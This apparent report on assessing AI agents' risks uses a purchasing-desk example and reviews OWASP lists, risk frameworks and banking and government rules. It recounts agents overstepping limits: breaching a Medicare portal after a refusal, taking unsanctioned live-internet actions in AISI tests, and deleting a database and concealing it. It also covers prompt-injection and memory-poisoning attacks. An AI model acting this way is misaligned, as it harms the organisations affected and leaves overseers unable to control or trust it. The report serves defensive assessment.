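Reviewing orders after they are placed can cover those that suppliers still let the desk cancel. The desk could also hold all orders until four o'clock, so that a clerk reviews the day's orders together before any go to a supplier. The clerk may then notice a pattern that is hard to see when approving orders separately, such as five laptops going to the same address.

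For large numbers of routine actions, this mixture looks better than approving every step. The case for it is weaker for high-stakes decisions, because Anthropic's experiment compared an automatic check with hurried human review, not with review by a competent person who has time to think.

### Unread approvals in ordinary use

People also approve drafts they haven't read. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about their everyday work. Some accepted outputs with little checking when they were in a hurry or the stakes seemed low, and one stopped looking closely after the tool had done well. Another became more careful only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

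If the equipment desk's clerk sends every draft unread, her catch rate is zero, and the drafting assistant is effectively answering staff by itself after a short delay. Similarly, a clerk who approves the ordering agent's actions without looking is an "approver" on Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy levels, but in practice hardly more than an "observer".

Whether an AI system is limited to bounded tasks or acts autonomously therefore depends partly on whether people actually review its output, and an organisation can move from one to the other without changing any permissions. Permissions still matter, because a tool that can only write drafts can't spend money, even if nobody reads them. But if an assessment rated the drafting assistant low-risk because "a person checks the output", it also needs evidence that someone does.

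### Evidence to ask for

Before counting review as a control, an assessor should ask for evidence that each condition holds.

| Condition | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Logs showing how many items each reviewer handles and how long each takes, including on busy days | Most approvals take a few seconds |
| Information | The screen that the reviewer sees | It shows the agent's summary but not the original request |
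| Competence | Who reviews, and whether they could do the task without the agent | Reviewers know the tool but not the purchasing rules |
| Power to stop | Recent rejections and what followed | There are none, or the reviewer had to do the work by hand |
| A moment before the effect | A test order that the reviewer leaves unanswered | The order goes through after a time limit |

The assessor will already know who can switch approvals off, and should also ask how often they do it, because even a well-designed review step has no effect in sessions that skip it.

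The project team should then measure the catch rate. At the equipment desk, it could add 50 wrong orders to the clerk's queue over a month and block them from reaching suppliers. The orders should look like finished work, with the right item but the wrong quantity, and some should arrive near the end of a busy day. The clerk should know that some orders are tests but not which ones. If she catches 40, her estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%.

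If the team can't provide a measured rate, the assessor should set *c* to zero and assess the agent as though nobody reviewed its actions. With the assumed figures, that means 20 wrong actions a day. The team then has to show that the agent's permissions, automatic checks and ways of undoing mistakes keep the damage acceptable.

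## Listing the risks that acting systems add

The project team can't show that the damage is acceptable until someone has listed what the ordering agent might do wrong. An assessor can start from existing classifications of AI risk. There are at least 74, according to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, and several now deal with agents. The ones for agents rest on different kinds of evidence, and none fits an equipment desk very well.

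### Published lists

The best-known lists come from OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security. One covers any application built on a language model, including chatbots. The other, released in December 2025, covers agents (OWASP, 2025).

OWASP's list of security risks for language-model applications already has an entry about actions, called "excessive agency". *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes it as a weakness that lets a system take damaging actions when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated. It rose from sixth in the 2025 edition to third in the August 2026 edition, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Misinformation also rose, from ninth to seventh, so the new ranking doesn't justify dropping questions about false output.

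OWASP (2026) tested its experts' views against thousands of real incidents, so its ranking is better evidence than a poll of those experts would be. But incident records include only failures that someone noticed and reported, and they don't show how many agents ran without trouble.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces a list of ten risks for agentic systems and illustrates some of them with real cases.

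| Entry | What happens | Case named at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| 2. Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits more authority than it should have | None |
| 4. Supply chain vulnerabilities | A component from elsewhere changes the agent's behaviour | GitHub MCP exploit |
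| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information in memory steers later tasks | Gemini memory attack |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | None |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | None |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action | None |
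| 10. Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts independently | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and his co-leads say that none of these risks is theoretical, but they name a case for only six. At least one of the six, the AutoGPT case, looks like a demonstration rather than an attack, since Sotiropoulos (2026, *Agentic Security*) credits it to a security firm. Most entries involve an attacker. The order for 40 headsets did not, so it fits better under excessive agency, for which OWASP lists plain model error as a common trigger.

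Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, start from what a system is able to do. Their Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which comes partly from Singapore's government technology agency, shares the abbreviation ARC with the TrustX framework but works differently. An assessor goes through it in three steps:

1. List the system's elements. These are its components (model, tools, instructions and memory), its design (how the agents connect, their access controls and the monitoring) and its capabilities. There are 13 capabilities, including code execution, internet search and business transactions.
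2. For each element, consider three ways to fail. The agent may perform badly, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction.
3. Name the hazard that results, such as a data breach or a disrupted service.

The organisation adds a risk to its register only if the risk has all three parts. Twenty elements and three failure modes give 60 combinations to consider, some of which make no sense. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping the risks that research or a real case supports.

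They prefer to list risks by capability rather than by tool because many tools do the same thing and one tool can do many things. A list of approved tools would need changing whenever the equipment desk switched search services, even though the risk stayed the same. But it might not need changing when a connector gained the ability to delete records.

In the headset order, the capability is business transactions and the failure is the agent's own, but none of the scheme's nine hazard categories covers money lost by mistake. The closest is "misrepresentation", which includes wrong information that leads to further errors. Khoo and colleagues offer the categories as a prompt for thinking, not a strict classification, so an assessor can add "financial loss".

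In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) took 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and had a language model, GPT-4o mini, write up to five risk scenarios for each. They used the resulting 8,356 scenarios and 233 recorded incidents and failures to build a classification with 15 categories, including one for financial losses. "Erroneous actions" made up 30.6% of the scenarios, and "capability erosion", in which workers lose skills and the ability to oversee the system, made up 21.3%. The scenarios mostly involved harm to workers when an agent supported a worker, but tended to involve operational failures and financial losses when the agent did the task alone.

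A model wrote the scenarios, so the percentages describe what it wrote, not how often anything goes wrong. The prompt also told it to consider technical, human and wider social risks, which probably affected the mix. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of 450 scenarios from their own occupations at an average of 4.03 out of 5, and a second model rated the whole set at 4.81, but a plausible risk can still be rare. The "erroneous actions" category also includes incorrect recommendations, which the drafting assistant could make as easily as the agent. The study can therefore help a team find risks it has overlooked, but not rank them.

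### Actions beyond what anyone authorised

An agent works towards a goal, and if one route fails, it may try another that nobody thought to forbid.

In June 2026, OpenAI had an agent research medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health system, and retrieved non-public files, according to documents tabled in parliament and reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent was internal, lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and was doing the task as part of a capability evaluation.

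The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, had a similar experience a month later. It ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, from 10 of the runs, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

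Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35 (3%).

Conditions in the British test differed greatly from those in an office. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. In some runs, though, an agent overstepped even when it had everything it needed for a legitimate solution. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, so the share of runs affected, about 8%, is not a usable estimate for risk assessments.

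The Medicare case is closer to office work, because the request was harmless and no attacker was involved. It raises the question of what an agent does when another system refuses it, which makes little sense to ask about a chatbot. At the equipment desk, the assessor can set a test copy of the purchasing system to reject an order and see whether the agent reports the problem, gives up, or splits the order into two smaller ones.

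### Prompt injection that ends in an action

The earlier experiments showed that text planted in a file or email can lead an agent to leak data. An example from OWASP helps explain why. An AI personal assistant has access to a mailbox so that it can summarise incoming messages, but the plug-in its developer chose can also send messages. A malicious email then tricks the assistant into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker.

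The developer could have prevented this by using a plug-in that only reads mail, connecting it through an account with read-only access, or making the user press "send" on each message. None of these measures requires the model to recognise the attack, which models do unreliably.

A similar weakness appeared in a commercial product, Microsoft's Copilot. In the EchoLeak case, as Sotiropoulos describes it, hidden text in an email could make Copilot send out data using the victim's permissions, without the victim clicking on anything.

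Many forms include a question about whether a system resists prompt injection. For an agent, the assessor should also find out which outsiders can put text in front of the system and what it could do after reading that text. The ordering agent reads requests from any member of staff and, if it searches suppliers' catalogues, product descriptions that the agency didn't write.

### Permissions that the task doesn't need

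OWASP traces excessive agency to three root causes:

- Excessive functionality, as when a tool for reading documents can also delete them, or a tool from an early trial remains available.
- Excessive permissions, as when the system needs to read a database but its account can also change the records.
- Excessive autonomy, as when a high-impact action goes ahead without independent approval.

Each cause has its own remedy. For example, removing the delete function does not stop an account from seeing every employee's files.

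An agent can also gain access that nobody granted it. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a coding assistant holds a powerful access token for a software repository. During a handover, the token leaks to a second agent with less access. An attacker who can send requests to the second agent could then publish or delete a private project. An assessor who checked only the permissions the agency had formally given the second agent would miss this risk.

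Excess permissions do no harm until something uses them, so a trial period without incidents is little evidence that they are safe. For each permission, the assessor should ask which part of the task would fail without it. Suppose an administrator set up the ordering agent's account by copying a clerk's. The agent may then be able to add new suppliers and approve invoices, though it needs neither permission to order a monitor.

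Like Li and Zhao, OWASP wants software outside the model to decide whether to allow an action. Its principle of "least agency" means granting only the minimum autonomy needed for safe, bounded tasks, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. An agency could satisfy least privilege and still break this principle, for example by letting an agent with narrow permissions place orders all night when the desk only needs it during office hours.

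### Errors that build up over many steps

A test of the drafting assistant measures one output at a time. An agent calls the model repeatedly, and the results of earlier calls guide later ones, so a mistake can affect the rest of the task.

Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent, and nobody repairs them. The chance that a task of *n* steps contains no error is then

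*p*ⁿ.

| Steps | 99% success per step | 99.9% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 93.2% | 99.3% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |

A model that gets 99 steps in 100 right would complete only about 60% of 50-step tasks without an error, and about 37% of 100-step tasks.

An order at the equipment desk might take seven steps: reading the request, checking the rules, searching the catalogue, checking stock, placing the order, updating the ticket and writing to the person who asked. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, about 34 of 500 monthly orders would contain at least one error, compared with five if the 1% error rate applied to whole orders.

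Real agents depart from the formula in several ways, and most of them improve the result.

**Repair.** An agent may notice an error message and try again, or the purchasing system may reject a malformed order. If the agent or its checks repair a share *r* of errors in time, the chance of finishing without an unrepaired error becomes

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ.

With *p* at 99% and four errors in five repaired, 82% of 100-step tasks would succeed, not 37%.

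Errors tend to cluster in hard tasks, so a model's average success rate per step can understate how many long tasks it completes without error. Suppose the model never fails a step in half of its tasks and succeeds at 98% of steps in the other half. Its average is 99% per step, and 57% of its 100-step tasks would contain no error. If every step had the same 99% chance of success, only 37% would.

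**Harmless errors.** A spelling mistake in a ticket counts as a failed step in the formula, although the right monitor still arrives.

A per-step rate from short tasks will be too optimistic if later steps are harder than earlier ones, perhaps because the agent has more material to keep track of. With 99% success for each of the first 50 steps and 98% for each of the next 50, only 22% of tasks would contain no error. An early mistake can also cause later ones. This doesn't change the share of tasks without any error, but it makes the faulty ones harder to repair because the later records agree with the mistake, as when the ticket and the order both listed 40 headsets.

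The formula is therefore a reason to test whole tasks, but a poor way to predict the result. The assessor should ask how many steps a typical task takes and what share of whole tasks, including the longest, the system completes correctly. The assessor can't work out either number from a vendor's accuracy figure for single answers.

### Effects that nobody can undo

An agent can delete a record, pay a supplier or disclose a file before anyone knows it has made a mistake. Sotiropoulos describes an agent on Replit, a coding platform, that invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a production database. According to Replit's chief executive, the agent then concealed the deletion.

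Whether someone can undo an action depends partly on how soon they find out about it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI discovered the breach after 54 days and took another 30 to tell the Australian government. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests. He said this had enabled it to report another case of improper access, in New South Wales, within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). Some actions, such as disclosing a confidential file to an outsider, can't be fully undone however soon they are detected.

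Cleaning up after an agent may also depend on other organisations. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the security alert but needed help from GitHub, the code-sharing platform, to remove what the agent had left there.

For each kind of action, the assessor should ask how long someone has to undo it and whether that person would notice a problem within that time. If a supplier accepts cancellations for 24 hours and a clerk reads the order log every Friday, the clerk will see an order placed on Monday too late to cancel it. A form with only a yes/no box for "reversible" would not show this, because the order could be marked as reversible.

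### Memory that carries a fault forward

Many agents store summaries, facts or earlier results and use them in later tasks. If something false gets into this memory, the agent can repeat the mistake long after the original text is gone. In the Gemini case on OWASP's list, an attacker's text entered the long-term memory of Google's assistant. Sotiropoulos says the false information could affect the assistant's behaviour weeks later.

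An agent's memory can cause errors even without an attacker. After the headset order, the equipment desk's agent might store a note that this team usually orders 40 of everything. Correcting the order would not remove the note, so the agent could get the team's next request wrong too.

An agent's behavior can also change after it has been approved. Sotiropoulos points out that developers increasingly use memory to adapt agents without retraining the model. Changes that a vendor would once have made in a controlled training process can then happen while the system is in use. The agent no longer behaves as it did in the test, but none of the usual scope triggers applies because the model version and permissions stay the same.

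An assessor should therefore ask what the agent remembers between tasks, who or what can add to that memory, and how to inspect it and remove false entries. It also helps to run the same test twice, once with an empty memory and once with a month of ordinary requests stored.

### Agents that act on one another's output

When one agent's output becomes another's input, there may be no person in between to notice a fault. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a security agent that mistakes ordinary network traffic for an attack. Other agents trust its alert and shut down parts of the network, causing an outage. An attacker can also send false messages by setting up a fake agent that the others accept as genuine.

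The evidence here is thinner than for prompt injection or excess permissions. The network outage is an illustration, and neither of OWASP's two entries about agents affecting one another came with a real case at the launch. AISI's tests supply a small one. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, together with instructions for reusing accounts and other things it had left behind. Later agents found them and used them. (This also means that the ten affected runs were not fully independent.)

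Nobody at AISI had connected those agents. They communicated through a public website, so an architecture diagram of only the official connections would have omitted the link. The assessor should ask which other systems read what this one writes, wherever it writes it, and which of them can act without a person.

Assessing systems separately can miss risks that arise when they are combined. At the equipment desk, the ordering agent may be acceptable because a clerk can correct its tickets, and a forecasting tool may be acceptable because it only reads closed tickets. If the forecast sets the next month's stock order before the clerk has corrected the tickets, the combination isn't acceptable, even though each assessment was right about its own system.

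### Nobody who clearly answers for the action

When the clerk sends a bad draft, it is clear who sent it. An order placed by an agent involves the vendor that supplied the model, the team that wrote its instructions, the administrator who gave it an account and perhaps a clerk who was supposed to watch it, and each can blame another. TechRepublic notes that many agents inherit the credentials of a person or another system, which makes it hard to tell who acted. If the agent uses the clerk's login, the purchasing log will show her name beside an order she never saw.

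In the Medicare case, the agent broke no current Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox for public tip-offs. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator, Information Age reports.

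The Australian government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a regulator and mandatory reporting, and is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent such behaviour by a model. Infobae notes that the government's statement gave no deadlines or penalties and didn't define when a model counts as out of control.

A purchasing agent is a simpler case because contracts and purchasing rules probably determine who pays for the headsets, though they may not determine who should have stopped the order. For human use, an assessment can record just the system owner's name. For an agent, the assessor also needs to know who is responsible for a wrong action within its permissions, whose account the action is logged under, and who must tell the people affected.

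### Which of these risks are new

Some of these risks already exist when a person uses a chatbot, but they become more likely or more serious when the system can act. Others rarely arise until a system can act.

| Risk | Drafting assistant | Ordering agent | New? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Can write something improper | Can do something improper | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Produces a misleading draft | Places an order or leaks a file | No, but more serious |
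| Excess permissions | Expose data to the person reading | Also allow unwanted changes | No, but more serious |
| Error build-up | The clerk reads each draft before the next step | Errors pass from step to step unread | No, but likelier |
| Irreversible effects | Usually need a person to act | Can follow directly from a tool call | Mostly |
| Stored memory | Causes wrong answers later | Causes wrong orders later | No, but more serious |
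| Interaction among agents | The clerk carries information between tools | Systems act on one another's output | Yes |
| Unclear responsibility | The clerk decided to send the draft | Nobody may have decided on the order | No, but likelier |

"New" here means new to an assessor of chat tools. Engineers have long dealt with automatic systems that trigger one another, and errors build up in the same way on any production line. People at an agency who already review access rights or test payment systems can therefore answer some of the questions about an agent, but they are less likely to know what it does after a refusal.

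Moving to an agent doesn't make every risk worse. In La Malfa and colleagues' scenarios, workers lost skills mostly where they still did the job with an agent's help. The old form's questions about staff therefore still apply to the drafting assistant and to any ordering work that clerks still do.

If an agency scores the eight risks, it should not average the scores. The Eticas team grades a risk by its worst result. In the team's worked example, GPT-4 revealed email addresses in 0% of trials without added pressure, 51% after one example of a model doing so, and 84% after three. The average, 45%, does not describe any of the three situations. Similarly, an ordering agent might do well on seven of the risks but have no way to cancel an order. It would have a good average score even though the agency would still have to pay for the headsets.

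## Choosing to exclude agents, extend the instrument or write a separate one

The equipment desk's questionnaire covers few of those eight risks. The agency could leave agents out of it, add questions about them, write a second instrument for them, or forbid them. It could also classify systems by their purpose, without special attention to whether they act. Governments and regulators have made all five choices in published documents. For each choice, an assessor needs to know what would then govern agents, because an agent that an instrument leaves out can keep running.

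### Exclusion in the US banking guidance

Banks rely on statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much money to hold against losses. Checking these models is called model risk management. On April 17, 2026, three US regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced their main guidance on it for the first time in 15 years.

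The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) excludes generative and agentic AI models from its scope, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving" in footnote 3. The exclusion therefore also covers generative models that are not agentic.

| System in a bank | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model that estimates how many borrowers will default | Yes | It turns data into quantitative estimates |
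| Assistant that drafts letters for an employee to check | No | It is generative |
| AI agent that releases payments | No | It is agentic |
| Software that releases payments by fixed rules | No | It has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |

The boundary depends on the technology, regardless of how closely a person supervises the system or how much harm it could do, so the drafting assistant and the payment agent get the same treatment.

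The agencies' stated reason for excluding agents is the pace of change in AI, not the severity of harm. A bank therefore can't take the exclusion as a finding that agents are low-risk or that they are too dangerous to use. Nor can a bank infer from it when the exclusion should end, since AI may keep changing quickly for years.

The body of the guidance suggests a better reason. The agencies define a model as a method that produces "quantitative estimates", and they say model risk may result from "decisions made based on model output", which is the output path again. One of their main tests compares a model's outputs with what later happened, such as predicted defaults with actual ones. That test won't show whether an agent should have had permission to make a payment. If the agencies had given this reason, banks would have known which parts of the method to replace.

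The footnote refers a bank to its own risk management and governance practices for anything outside the guidance. The exclusion has a limited effect on a bank's legal position because the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. The guidance is also meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators can still act against a bank for breaking the law or for unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

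Examiners also kept asking about agents. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that in June examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions screening, and to say whether they had kill switches. By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), examiners were asking what limits banks placed on agents, how banks approved the agents' actions and how they could shut the agents down. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. If the accounts are right, examiners were asking about agents that the guidance did not cover, and banks had to guess what a good answer would look like.

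#### The argument in American Banker

The main criticism appeared in an American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. It accepts that the 2011 guidance did not fit language models and that applying it rigidly was slowing their use, but objects to "removing a framework without replacing it". Under the old guidance, each model had an owner, an independent validator, performance thresholds and monitoring duties. When several agents in one process use each other's output, it is much less clear who has those roles. Any organisation could use the piece's closing test of whether it could name the person accountable for each of its agents without first making a phone call.

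A second opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, defends the agencies. It argues that no fixed framework could keep up with the technology, that banks' other duties still apply, and that nobody can fully validate a system before launch if it keeps changing afterwards. It adds that slow validation is also risky, since attackers can use AI against a bank without validating it first.

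These are good arguments against the old validation method, which the critic had already agreed to drop, but weaker arguments for putting nothing in its place. By October, examiners were asking about limits, approval and shutdown. Those questions would have been just as useful in April, and they don't depend on which model a bank uses.

The second piece also points to a practical difficulty with any exclusion. Output from a generative tool that is out of scope can pass through a bank's credit models, which are in scope, and into its reserves for expected losses. A validator who checks only the credit model may not notice that one of its inputs now comes from a system nobody has assessed. An organisation that excludes agents from an instrument should still check whether an agent feeds any of the systems the instrument covers.

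In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice that came with the guidance, the agencies promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including agents. Such a request collects views before the agencies decide whether to act, and it imposes no rules. Two weeks later, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said regulators should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026).

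The request seems not to have appeared by mid-November. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described it as planned on July 9. A later summary of the regulatory background, in Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), mentions no such request. (The FDIC has published one of its own, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* makes clear that it concerns IT examinations.)

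### Extension in the OCC's later framework

The OCC, one of the three regulators, has since filled part of the gap. On November 4, about six and a half months after the exclusion, it announced a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows an executive order of September 2026 that told US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". The framework therefore covers ordinary banking software as well as the most advanced systems, and anyone searching federal documents for rules on AI now has to search for both terms.

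In its framework, OCC (2026) tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because AI introduces, amplifies or modifies risks that banks already manage, such as operational, compliance and credit risk. A bank whose agent pays the wrong account, for example, already has people and procedures for handling payment errors. The framework adds AI considerations to those procedures in sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit.

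The April guidance set its scope by type of technology, but the November framework suggests classifying a use by its possible consequences, the "transfer of agency" to the system, and the degree of human oversight. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Both systems were out of scope under the April guidance.

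The OCC applies this through four illustrative tiers. Steptoe lists seven factors for choosing between them: the consequences of the decision, whether it can be reversed, its effect on customers or finances, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, and provenance (whether the system comes from the bank or a supplier). According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the lowest tier is for tools under full human control that handle no sensitive data, and the highest is for partly or fully autonomous uses with a high impact on consumers or finances. The OCC prescribes no scoring formula, so two examiners could place the same agent in different tiers.

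Several parts of the framework would help the equipment desk:

- **Purpose.** A bank may write down what a system may access and do, in terms that someone can test. Action outside that purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable, as Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains. If the desk's agent bought a perfectly good monitor from a supplier it had no authority to use, that would count.
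- **Review.** The OCC distinguishes approval before an action from active monitoring with a practical ability to intervene, and examiners may ask whether reviewers have the expertise, information, capacity and authority to stop something. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* notes that a nominal approval amounting to little more than a click won't necessarily be enough.
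- **Failure without an outage.** An agent can keep running normally while it does the wrong thing, so a monitor that only checks whether the system is up will miss the problem. The OCC's suggested controls include limits on the rate of actions, automatic cut-offs and tested fallback procedures.
- **Change.** More authority, more data or a new ability to carry out transactions can alter an agent's risk even if the model stays the same, as the desk's purchasing account did.

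The framework's weakness is that it doesn't require banks to do any of this. The OCC writes that a bank "may" document something or "could" consider it, creates no new supervisory expectations, and does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Banks still can't use it to find out the minimum they must do for an agent. The framework also applies only to banks the OCC supervises. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), and their umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers in September.

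A defender could reply that examiners don't need new duties, because existing law already reaches most of the harm. Before the framework came out, Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had some of the tools they needed. The argument is persuasive for banks, which examiners visit regularly. But an ordinary public agency may have no examiner, so if its extended questionnaire is optional, probably nobody will ask for the answers.

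#### Extending a general framework

The University of California, Berkeley's profile for agentic AI, published in February 2026, extends NIST's general AI risk framework, which isn't specific to any industry and organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation that already follows NIST can keep its structure and staff and add the material on agents to each function. Both documents are voluntary, so only the parts the organisation adopts apply to its agents.

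Averaged scores are a particular problem in an extended form, because the old questions can outvote the new ones. Suppose the desk's form has 20 questions about text and data, each scored from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk), and the agency adds five about actions. The ordering agent scores 1 on all the old questions and 3 on all the new ones. Its average is

(20 × 1 + 5 × 3) ÷ 25 = 1.4,

which rounds to low. The agency has asked the right questions and arrived at the same rating as before. The remedy is to let a bad answer about authority or autonomy raise the rating by itself. Oregon's framework has a similar problem in another form, since it names agents in its scope but leaves their permissions out of its tier criteria.

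### Separate instruments from NIST and Singapore

NIST itself is taking another route for security. Its publication SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, and an overlay adapts those controls to one kind of system. In NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the institute proposes five overlays:

- adapting and using a generative assistant
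- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for developers

The stated purpose of the overlays is to give practical guidance for different types of systems and their components. The split between assistants and agents matches the difference between the desk's two tools. Separating single agents from multiple agents also makes sense, because multiple agents exchange messages that need protection. Because every overlay draws on the same catalogue, an organisation using both an assistant and an agent would not need two unrelated sets of controls.

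The agent overlays, however, are still only planned. NIST's project page, last updated on October 20, 2026, lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026, but no draft for agents. An agency that excluded agents from its questionnaire "because the NIST overlay covers them" would be sending its staff to a document they could not yet use. Even once finished, the overlays will focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, as California's impact ratings do, so they may do little about the 40 headsets.

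Singapore's IMDA finished its separate document sooner. The January 2026 edition of its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. IMDA wrote a separate framework because agents can reach sensitive data and change things in the world, for instance by updating a database or making a payment. The framework is guidance, not law. It builds on Singapore's earlier frameworks for AI in general and for generative AI, so an organisation there would read it alongside them.

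A separate instrument can contain questions specific to agents, so nobody has to work around wording about drafts and readers. But someone has to decide which instrument applies, and the answer can change after the decision. For example, a developer can switch off a coding assistant's approvals in a few seconds, and the assistant should then be assessed differently. If one office owns the form for assistants and another owns the form for agents, each may reasonably think the other is responsible for the system.

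Supporters of separate instruments can answer that every instrument has a boundary somewhere, and that a visible one is easier to check than a few extra questions at the end of a long form. That seems right if all systems go through a single intake, where one person assigns each to an instrument and hears about later changes. The case for a separate instrument also depends on how many agents an agency has. An agency with 60 AI tools and one agent would put a lot of effort into writing, approving and teaching a second instrument that one team uses once, but with 30 agents the effort starts to be worthwhile.

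### Prohibition in Georgia

The State of Georgia's *Mitigating the Risks of Generative AI*, a short, undated rubric, rules out autonomy and so does not address how to assess an agent. AI "should never have autonomous decision-making capabilities", and a person should review its inputs and outputs "across all stages of AI use". The rubric gives no reason for the rule. Its other headings, on accuracy, sensitive data, bias and transparency, suggest that it was written mainly with people who use a chatbot to write or look things up in mind.

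The rule is clear enough to stop an ordering agent that nobody supervises. Other cases are harder because the rubric does not define "decision". When the first monitor is out of stock, the desk's agent chooses a different one, which may or may not count as a decision. The rubric also permits chatbots for user support, but a chatbot normally answers at once, so it is hard to see how a person could review every answer first. The drafters may have meant the rule to cover only decisions with real consequences, but then officials have to judge for themselves which decisions qualify.

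Academic support for a ban is narrower than Georgia's wording. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, argues that risks to people grow as users give up more control, and that risks to safety are the most worrying. Mitchell and her colleagues oppose systems at the top of their scale, which can write and run new code without limits set in advance. They see both benefits and risks below that level, and favour systems over which people keep some control. A purchasing agent that can order only catalogue items is well below the top level, so citing the paper in support of Georgia's rule applies an argument about the most autonomous systems to much more limited ones.

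Mitchell's later work with Ghosh and Passi raises an objection to the rule. If agents weaken people's ability to oversee them, requiring people to review everything may produce only the appearance of oversight. At the equipment desk, a manager could formally comply by having one clerk click through all 400 daily actions.

One reply is that Georgia's rule, taken seriously, forbids that arrangement too, because clicking through actions isn't reviewing them. An agency that can't review 400 actions would have to go back to the drafting assistant, losing little but some convenience. Prohibition then looks sensible, especially where the actions are irreversible and no one on staff knows how to assess an agent. It is harder to justify when the agent's mistakes are easy to correct.

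A ban also leaves an organisation unprepared for an agent that arrives anyway. Vendors may add AI functions to a product the organisation already uses without it realising what has changed, as National Law Review warns about banks. Georgia's rubric has no questions about what a system may change, who can switch it off or how to undo its actions, because it prohibits agents. An agency that bans agents still needs someone to check periodically whether its permitted tools have gained the ability to act.

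### Purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to AI systems in general, but most of its heavier duties depend on what a system is for. It lists high-risk uses in fields such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products can also be high-risk. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

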